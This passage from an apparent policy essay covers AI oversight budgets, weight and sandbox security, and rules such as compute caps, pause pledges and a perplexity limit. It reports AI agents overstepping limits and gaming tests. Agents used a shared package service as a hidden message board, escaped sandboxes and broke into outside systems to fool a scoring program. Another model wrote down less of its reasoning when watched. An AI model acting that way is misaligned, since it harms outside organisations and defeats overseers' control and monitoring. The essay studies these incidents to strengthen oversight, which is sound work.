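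The delay also hurts customers. When the lab reaches the endpoint, capability research no longer needs its chips. If those chips can serve customers immediately, the customers' share jumps to 95%, and every day of delay postpones that jump. Taking safety compute from customers beforehand then sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. If the chips can't serve customers, perhaps because the company built them into systems suited only to training, customers lose much less by waiting, so it is better to take the compute from capability research. In the main version, the two options break even when the customers' share after the endpoint is 63.5%.

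For a small sacrifice, taking compute from capability research as well as from customers hardly affects safety. At the 11.5% limit, plans that may also cut capability research lower the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.9 percentage points more than the best plan that takes compute only from customers. The source matters more for larger sacrifices, because each further chip taken from customers reduces the value of their services by more than the last. Once customers lose about 30% of that value, taking chips from capability research requires a smaller sacrifice, even if customers could use every chip it frees. At six times the original sacrifice, the best plans that also cut capability research bring the chance of catastrophe down to between 14% and 21%, compared with 30% if the compute comes only from customers.

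Whether safety compute should come from research or from customers also depends on how much compute research already has. When research has a large share, taking one percentage point from it causes less delay, and Gan finds that safety compute should come from research whenever research has more than 64% of the total. Anthropic's prospectus shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, free users and internal use. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability work and not from customers, whose demand it already can't fully meet. That is reasonable if most of the 73% is research, but free users and internal use may account for enough of it to bring research's share below 64%. Estimates he cites put OpenAI's research share at about three quarters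 of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the better source of safety compute for that company may have changed within a year.

Gan's assumption about customers matters just as much. If the value of extra service tails off faster than the square root implies, research should give up computing power even when customers can use every freed chip. If it tails off more slowly, customers should give up computing power whether or not they can use every freed chip. Gan chose the square root to value services and did not estimate it from data. His model is therefore useful for deciding what a regulator should measure, but it is a weak basis for setting a minimum share for customers.

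### What the risk figures depend on

Gan bases the effectiveness of safety research in his model on a judgment from the AI Futures Project, which is also the source of the 75% and the 18 months. He translates that judgment into the assumption that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Because he fits the model to this assumption, safety research is bound to be productive in it, so the fall to 51% isn't independent evidence that safety research works.

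Gan also tested other assumptions. In the table, safety gets a constant 14.5% of compute, taken from customers, and the underlying dangers are the same as in the main version.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With 14.5% of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
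| A quarter of the final danger persists after the endpoint | 96% | 85% |
| All of the final danger persists after the endpoint | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The chance at full speed changes with the productivity of safety research, because this affects how much good safety's existing 5% of compute does. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, nearly tripling its compute lowers the risk by about one percentage point. The main version also assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms top experts, for instance because an AI still under control then helps to align its successors. This assumption is very favourable, since the most capable systems would still be running.

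The model includes rivals only as a limit on delay. It also assumes that the lab has no interests of its own and that a regulator can see exactly how the lab uses its compute. Competition gives real companies reasons to exaggerate their safety budgets.

### The case against a fixed share

A company that has to spend 15% of its compute on safety can meet part of the requirement by relabeling capability work as safety work. Suppose its reported safety share rises from 5% to 15%, but two thirds of the increase is relabeled capability work. The real share is then 8.3%, and by Gan's formula safety knowledge grows about 15% faster than before, not 37% faster as the regulator expects. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or only running one, but not for what purpose. As with the exemption for safety work in Anthropic's waiting period, somebody would have to examine the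 work itself, and a regulator would need to define safety research narrowly enough to exclude ordinary product improvement. A very narrow definition, however, could exclude useful work that doesn't fit the expected categories.

Even genuine safety research can speed up capabilities. Gan tests this by supposing that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.5% then makes capability research only about 2% faster, and the chance of catastrophe is 58.7% instead of 58.1%. If safety compute advanced capability as much as capability research does, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 8%. An automated alignment researcher might come close to that, since a system that can do alignment research could probably do other machine-learning research too. This is a good reason to choose projects carefully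 and control who can use the results, but a speed-up of 2% to 8% seems too small to justify leaving safety research short of compute.

Extra compute may also help little, because some safety work depends mainly on people and good ideas. A team of 25 can design only so many experiments, however many chips it has. A fixed minimum can then lead a company to run large, unnecessary experiments to use up its allocation. This is a good reason not to jump immediately to a high share, but a weaker reason to refuse requests from researchers who have work ready to run, as OpenAI reportedly did. A company could check whether compute is holding back safety work by counting the approved experiments waiting for chips. If many are waiting, more compute would probably help. If none are, the company should probably hire researchers first.

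Uncertainty about how productive safety research will be is a weaker objection than it seems. In Gan's model, a regulator who set a constant share of computing power for safety in advance did almost as well as one who already knew how well safety research works. As long as safety work did not also speed up capabilities, the lack of that knowledge raised the chance of catastrophe by no more than 0.3 percentage points under his main settings, and by at most 1.1 points when he varied them. Keeping the share constant raised the risk much more, with a 58% chance of catastrophe compared with 51% under his front-loaded plan. At least in this model, a rule that required more safety compute at the start of a period of rapid progress would therefore do better than a uniform minimum.

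The remaining objection is that some people would lose access to useful services and, if capability research slows, new medicines and other discoveries may arrive later. In the version of Gan's model where freed chips can't serve customers, the best constant plan delays progress by up to 1.2 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe by a further 2.85 percentage points. If reaching the endpoint would immediately prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year, a 1.2-month delay would mean about 6 million deaths. No assumption could be more favourable to speed. If losing control of AI killed all 8 billion people, which Gan doesn't assume, the lower risk would save about 230 million lives on average.

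The comparison depends on the size of the risk. On the same assumptions, if the initial chance of catastrophe were only about 1%, the same proportional reduction would save roughly as many lives as were lost to the delay. Below that level, slowing research to free compute for safety would do more harm than good by this measure, and a company would do better to find the compute elsewhere.

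## Security of models and test environments

Money and computing power for safety research do little good if someone steals the model, or if the model breaks out of the test meant to examine it. A security budget therefore needs to cover both keeping outsiders away from the model's weights and keeping the model inside its test environment, usually an isolated computer system called a sandbox.

As models become more capable, both the models and their test environments become harder to secure. The weights are worth more, because they contain the results of everything the company spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that reproducing a model requires the chips, the data and the training methods. A thief with the weights needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its design, which the weights may reveal. Training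 GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief could generate a million words for less than $7.

A sandbox that held the last model may not hold the next one, because a model that programs better is also better at finding flaws in the software around it. Even 10,000 runs without a breakout are weak evidence that the sandbox will hold a successor that can find flaws the old model couldn't. The sandbox also changes over time. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated edits, made over days or weeks, can together open an unintended security gap.

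### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies, and defined five levels of protection for model weights, based on the kind of attacker a company could probably stop at each level. Level 1 stops amateurs and Level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write requirements for that level.

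The levels describe attackers, so a company can't tell from them what share of its staff should work on security. That share depends partly on how the company works. A company that keeps its weights in two data centres has fewer places to guard than one whose researchers keep copies on laptops, as the FAR.AI speaker said some still did.

Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets. They take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect, and most people who use a model never need to read its weights. Research methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. RAND found 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposed a separate set of five levels for protecting it.

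Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security among the areas where the company must improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, argues for a national effort to reach the top level.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do, and it relied on sandboxes to contain the models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared, internet-connected internal service that supplied software packages. They used this service to leave notes for one another and later to escape the sandboxes.

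| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during a cybersecurity test | An alert led staff to the test, but on-call responders advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had already taken over | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
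| 8 to 13 July | Found new ways out and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 19 to 20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

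METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those tasks were impossible, and removing them would have removed much of the reason for the attack. But an unsolved task may be hard rather than impossible, and testers need hard tasks to measure more capable models.

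OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the test favours the monitors, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour. They may do less well on a different kind of incident.

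The isolation was also weaker than it seemed. OpenAI had blocked the direct route to the internet but left an indirect one through the package service, and many test runs shared the same login to that service. A sandbox and a network restriction amount to a single barrier if an agent can get past both by breaking into one service, though a company may count them as two.

Staff saw warning signs three times before the break-in, so better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on the results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In June, responders worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet the leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board,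 but agents had set up another by 8 July. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests the old rules were not clear enough.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

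These models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first, and each responded differently to signs that they were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's working data.
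- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though by then it had already broken in.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents in different circumstances are not a controlled comparison.

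In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it only used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic later reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 39%. Checking the riskiest tests first could have improved the odds, but only if Anthropic had known which tests were risky, and it believed that the tests in these six runs had no internet connection.

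Other developers had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a break-in by a Meta model in August, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Developers that use the same outside tester can benefit from its experience, but a mistake by that tester may affect all of them.

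### How much was a shortage of resources?

In its summary of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI blames the models' behaviour, gaps in its safeguards and poor escalation of warnings. It does not blame a lack of money or staff. Anthropic blames its own break-ins mainly on the misunderstanding with Irregular and the missing layers of defence, along with its models' reasoning and recklessness.

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies have invested so little in alignment, oversight and infrastructure that it now hurts their own business. The incidents are consistent with that, but also with a well-funded security team that focused on the wrong places.

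Anthropic's experience fits the second explanation quite well. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which drew in engineers and took priority over other work. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their normal jobs, and most had done so by early summer. The company concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. When it later reviewed them, it found all three incidents by the second day, so a lack of staff or computing power can't have been the main obstacle.

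Anthropic's clearest admission of a shortage is that by spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could check them. A person had to judge every environment that its software flagged, and faults began to appear faster than staff could remove them. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also learned that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

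This is direct evidence for part of the argument about timing. Anthropic's review budget did not have to be cut to become inadequate, because the amount of material to review had grown. The company makes the same point about its security as a whole, where exposure was increasing faster than defences and a fixed capacity was no longer enough.

The shortage may also have contributed to the break-ins. Anthropic suspects that models learn to cheat in flawed training environments, and that this makes them more willing to ignore limits elsewhere. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave as much.

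The experiment supports a link between cheating in training and breaking out of tests. It provides little evidence of how large the effect was in July, because Anthropic used a concentrated set of bad environments in the experiment but had tried to remove such environments from its production models' training mixture. The company calls the link a hypothesis. Even if flawed training made the models more reckless, blocking their internet access would have prevented all three break-ins.

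### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review turned up the first suspicious transcripts. Before restarting its internal tests, it installed software that watches for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The software blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

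- keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and verify this before every test
- have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task can be solved
- tell the model what it may and may not touch
- monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes out of bounds

Most of these measures would have helped in at least one of the summer's incidents, and several are cheap. Checking that a task can be solved matters because agents that can't succeed within the rules often look for a way around them.

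OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and on all tool use by models in the more capable Astra class. It is also placing two independent network barriers around high-risk work, so that breaking into one service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. After the incident, it locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack. It is developing a system that would end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

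One of the most effective changes, which may cost very little, is to test models with the same instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use. OpenAI found that this could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems during the test more than 100-fold. The company measured this after the incident, on the same kind of test that had gone wrong, so the benefit elsewhere could be smaller.

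Anthropic's spring effort had mostly concerned the weights and internal systems. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Mathur reports that by the end of November it had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments. By then it had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

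Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude. It has reason to worry about suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) describes how outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model in 2026 after a chain of breaches at other companies. But code that Claude writes may contain flaws that Claude can't see, so Anthropic would need a different kind of reviewer to get the full benefit of replacing that software.

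The company has also postponed training its next model because it raised the safety and security standard it must meet first. Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses whether the advance is safe and whether the resulting model could still be monitored. A design that hides a model's reasoning could weaken every later monitor that relies on that reasoning, and rejecting the design is much cheaper before a training run than after.

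### What outsiders have measured

Outsiders have examined the Hugging Face attack more closely than the repairs that followed it. For METR's investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, so METR's findings can't show whether the new safeguards work.

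The repairs have had some outside checking. OpenAI says that JFrog, which develops the package software that the agents exploited, worked with it to reproduce the flaws and validate the patches, and that CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, helped validate its key findings. These are useful checks on particular faults, but the public knows of them mainly through OpenAI. Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent review by METR. METR's later study of the company, which KTVU also describes, measured how fast Anthropic was developing AI, not how secure it was.

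The figure of 18,000 repaired issues comes from Amodei, who said that AI was uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry. A count of repairs can't show how many flaws remain, and a larger count may mean only that a company searched harder.

A second search could provide an estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose outsiders examine a copy of Anthropic's systems from before the repairs and find 1,000 flaws, 900 of which are already on the company's list of about 18,000. That would suggest that Anthropic had found about 90% of all the flaws, so there were about 20,000 in total and about 2,000 remain. If only 300 were on the list, the total would be about 60,000, and about 42,000 would remain.

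This method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams used Claude, they would probably find and miss many of the same flaws, and the result would make the system look more secure than it is. The outsiders would do better to use different tools and to rank the flaws by severity, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

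### What security costs

Stronger security takes time from research. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face incident required substantial engineering effort and delayed its frontier work. During Anthropic's spring security effort, product teams stopped developing most new features. Once memory of the last incident fades, a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to relax the rules.

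Rules that make ordinary work too slow also encourage engineers to find ways around them. The SL5 standard recognises this problem and calls for "productivity-optimised" requirements. This is sensible if it means removing steps that add no protection, but it would be dangerous if a company could use it to justify dropping any step that researchers dislike.

Security can also make tests less informative. The safeguards that protect customers would probably have prevented much of the harm at Hugging Face, but they would have stopped OpenAI from measuring what its models could do without them. A sandbox with no internet access is safer, but it may hide how a model behaves on real systems. Developers need some tests with fewer safeguards. They should spend more on isolation and monitoring for those tests than for ordinary use, but in July OpenAI and Anthropic did something closer to the opposite.

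Outside scrutiny is also harder. Anthropic said in July that it would publish one transcript but couldn't yet release others, because it had to protect the organisations its models had attacked. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders more reliant on the company's own account. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that experts can't validate Anthropic's claims about Mythos, which it withheld from the public, without at least a limited release for independent evaluation.

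METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has counted 44 cases in which major developers' agents escaped a test environment, falsified their results or did something their users didn't want. A commenter on the copy of METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive, and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

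Companies can grant much of this access without increasing the risk to their weights, because an investigator can run a model through an interface that doesn't allow copying. Research methods are harder to protect, since investigators will remember what they read about how a company trains its models. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit some access, but they could also use it as an excuse to limit the rest. A company that refuses access on security grounds should say whether it is protecting weights, research methods or another organisation's data, because each calls for a different restriction.

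## Rules that keep an oversight budget from being cut

A company can promise time for testing, more reviewers and better security, then withdraw them when a launch is running late. Four kinds of rule could make that harder: a minimum share of resources for oversight, a gate that stops work until a check is finished, independent authority for the people who check, and a cap on the compute used for AI research. Each rule is weak if the people it restrains can change it.

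### A minimum share

A floor protects only the resource it covers. Suppose a company must give 20% of its compute to safety research and also has 100 people reviewing its models' work. A manager in a hurry could move 50 of them to product work, and the company would still meet the requirement. A compute floor wouldn't have helped Anthropic in spring 2026, when it had too few people to check its training environments.

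A minimum oversight budget tied to workload would better protect review as output grows. If each reviewer were limited to 50 changes a day, a company that doubled its output would have to find more reviewers, decide openly which changes could skip review, or let changes wait. Reviewers could still approve changes they hadn't read properly, so the company would also need to plant flaws and measure how many the reviewers catch.

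Who can lower a minimum budget also matters. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders promised safety research 20% of the company's compute, and then decided each quarter how much the team would get. If reductions had needed approval from a board committee or a regulator, the leaders would at least have had to ask and give a reason. Outsiders would still need audited figures, because a company can meet a published percentage by relabelling other work as safety research.

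### Gates and the promise to pause

A gate holds up work until a check is finished, so the people who want that work done have a reason to pay for the check. A gate before public release doesn't stop a company from using an untested model to build the next one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is in broad use across the company. In a passage that Lifland quotes and supports, Amodei says he wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

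Most existing gates are in companies' own safety policies. A typical policy names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and lists the safeguards the company must have before it goes further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies, although twenty had agreed to publish one. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ so much that outsiders find it hard to verify whether a model has crossed one. They warn that without common minimums, companies may compete to lower their standards.

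Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise of this kind. From its first version in 2023, it committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would now not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead publishes safety goals and regular risk reports.

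Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company couldn't provide some of the promised safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, without government help. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

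These are serious reasons, and the argument about rivals is consistent with the race models, in which one company's restraint achieves less than a rule for everyone. But the new condition is weakest when companies are close together, which is when those models predict the strongest pressure to cut precautions. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. Still, in November 2026 it postponed its next training run without the old promise, so it was still willing to delay after loosening the policy. But the looser policy made delay a choice, and a later chief executive, or the same one in a tighter race, could decide against it.

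By October 2024, the older promise also had an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to publicly acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework in April 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes it as allowing OpenAI to relax safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

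The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little harm. But if a rival has released a model that might escape human control, a second such model adds another chance of disaster. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, so a careless competitor could lower the standard at both companies.

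The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute's panel of seven outside reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, which are matters of judgment, but less so about the pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new wording. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the pauses of that summer and autumn, so its finding covers the companies' commitments and not what they have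 done since.

### Authority for the people who check

The *AI Safety Index* also examines who can stop a deployment. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks, but the company's leaders can override it, and the institute wants them to lose that power. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI for making deployment decisions when a threshold is crossed.

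If executives could not override its refusals, a small oversight group would have the last word on products worth billions of dollars, and executives might respond by appointing people who rarely say no. A milder rule would let them override a refusal if they sent their reasons to the board and a regulator within a few days, so they could not do it quietly. Either rule would also have to protect the group's budget and jobs, because NASA's safety staff had trouble objecting to the shuttle programme that funded them.

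Outsiders can get some evidence of whether checkers have real authority by asking how often they have refused to approve a launch and what the company did next. If the company delayed the launch after each of several refusals, the authority is probably real. A record with no refusals is harder to interpret, because the models may have been safe or the checkers may have learned which answers their employer would accept. The record is more informative if it also includes launches that engineers withdrew before anyone had to refuse them.

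### A cap on compute for AI research

A cap limits the work that creates the need for checking. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's most concrete version. Companies would use no more than a set share of their compute for research that makes AI more capable, and the rest would serve customers, support safety research or sit idle.

In one example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research without significant capability benefits rises from 4% to 11%. Customers get most of the freed compute, but safety research could still nearly triple. A cap on capability research doesn't guarantee that increase, because a company could give all the freed compute to customers.

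Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A company that cuts research from 64% of its compute to 15% has less than a quarter of its former research compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model, its research compute returns to the old level after 6 × log₂(64/15), or about 12.6 months. It then keeps growing, about a year behind where it would have been. Progress also depends on better algorithms and on how much research AI does, so this calculation only checks the rough size of the estimate. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

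Enforcing a cap would require each company to log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify the jobs. An independent auditor would check the result before publication. Classification is the most difficult step. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This closes the easiest loophole, but it also puts some valuable safety work under the cap, where it competes with ordinary capability research.

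An auditor must confirm that the company's visible chips are doing what it claims and that it has no hidden ones. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every other rule needs the same checks. A company could obey a training ban in the data centres inspectors know about while training in another. It could also evade a waiting period by having a restricted model do research through its public service, or by using a rival's model.

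Verified figures could also weaken the case for clauses that let a company cut its precautions in response to rivals. A company that could see how much compute its competitors actually used for capability research would have less reason to cut precautions on suspicion alone. But if the figures showed that a rival was racing, the company would have a better excuse to cut them.

### Safety cases or fixed caps

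In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to present a safety case, a structured safety argument, before training continues. Altman later said that developers should agree on how to look for flaws in ("red-team") these cases by the time they first use a model, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*. Amodei similarly wants rules that stop a company from training or using a model past a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match, the Associated Press reported.

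The AI Futures Project prefers a cap that applies whatever the evidence shows. Lifland argues that the science of assessing these risks is so poor that officials can't avoid contested judgments. A conditional rule might hold back one company but not another, or apply one week and not the next. Delaying only the training run also lets software improvements build up. The company can use them all at once when it gets permission, and a spy could steal them in the meantime.

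OpenAI's release of Astra shows why a gate needs a rule for inconclusive test results. According to a second-hand account by 80,000 Hours, the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. 80,000 Hours also reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If a developer may continue unless someone proves danger, weak tests help it get through the gate. Requiring it to stop until someone shows that the model is safe enough gives it a strong reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones would hold it back.

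Even a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer depends on the quality of the developer's safety argument, as the error-filled safety case for the Nimrod aircraft showed.

Caps have the opposite weakness because they require no checks on any particular model. A company under a 15% cap could train a dangerous model slowly and deploy it the day training ends. Caps also slow safe and dangerous research equally. The AI Futures Project concedes that a well-run system based on measured risk would be ideal. Under such a system, companies would gain from agreeing to use safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, and could move ahead when they had a strong safety case. But the project objects that risk assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with them than with a fixed cap.

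Some AI safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, would rather restrict which models a company may use for its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) responds to Hubinger and concludes that compute caps are about as good as these restrictions or slightly better. It recommends using both if politically feasible, because caps slow research immediately while the restrictions have more effect in the long run.

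A gate that stays closed until the check is finished seems to protect an oversight budget better than a cap does, because neglecting the check delays the people who are in a hurry. A cap gives the checkers more time but doesn't stop their employer from moving them to other work.

### Pachocki's shared limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on a common limit for their models and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better. This would require advances such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

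For each position in a text, a model gives a probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p,

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki's post gives values of L for text from OpenAI's own codebase, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

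| Model or range | L | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Began to resolve open mathematics problems |
| Expected next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities |

Developers measure perplexity anyway, and it changes smoothly, so a company can see a limit approaching. But a difference of only 0.06 to 0.08 separates the model that began to resolve open problems from the range where OpenAI expects the next important capabilities. A slightly easier test text could put the same model on the other side of a limit. Other companies also train and test on different data, and they don't have OpenAI's codebase.

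Pachocki acknowledges these problems, and also that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without its perplexity falling. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and keep improving the model by other means. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes the same point about any gain made after pretraining. Developers are also normally tempted to cheat to raise their scores, but under a limit they might prefer a model that predicts the test text badly and everything else well.

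Pachocki named neither a starting limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, and no other developer had agreed to the idea when he published it. An agreement could also be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so companies would probably need the government's involvement or a new law. This legal risk is an obstacle to shared limits, but it doesn't prevent a company from setting its own.

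### Paying, publishing and auditing

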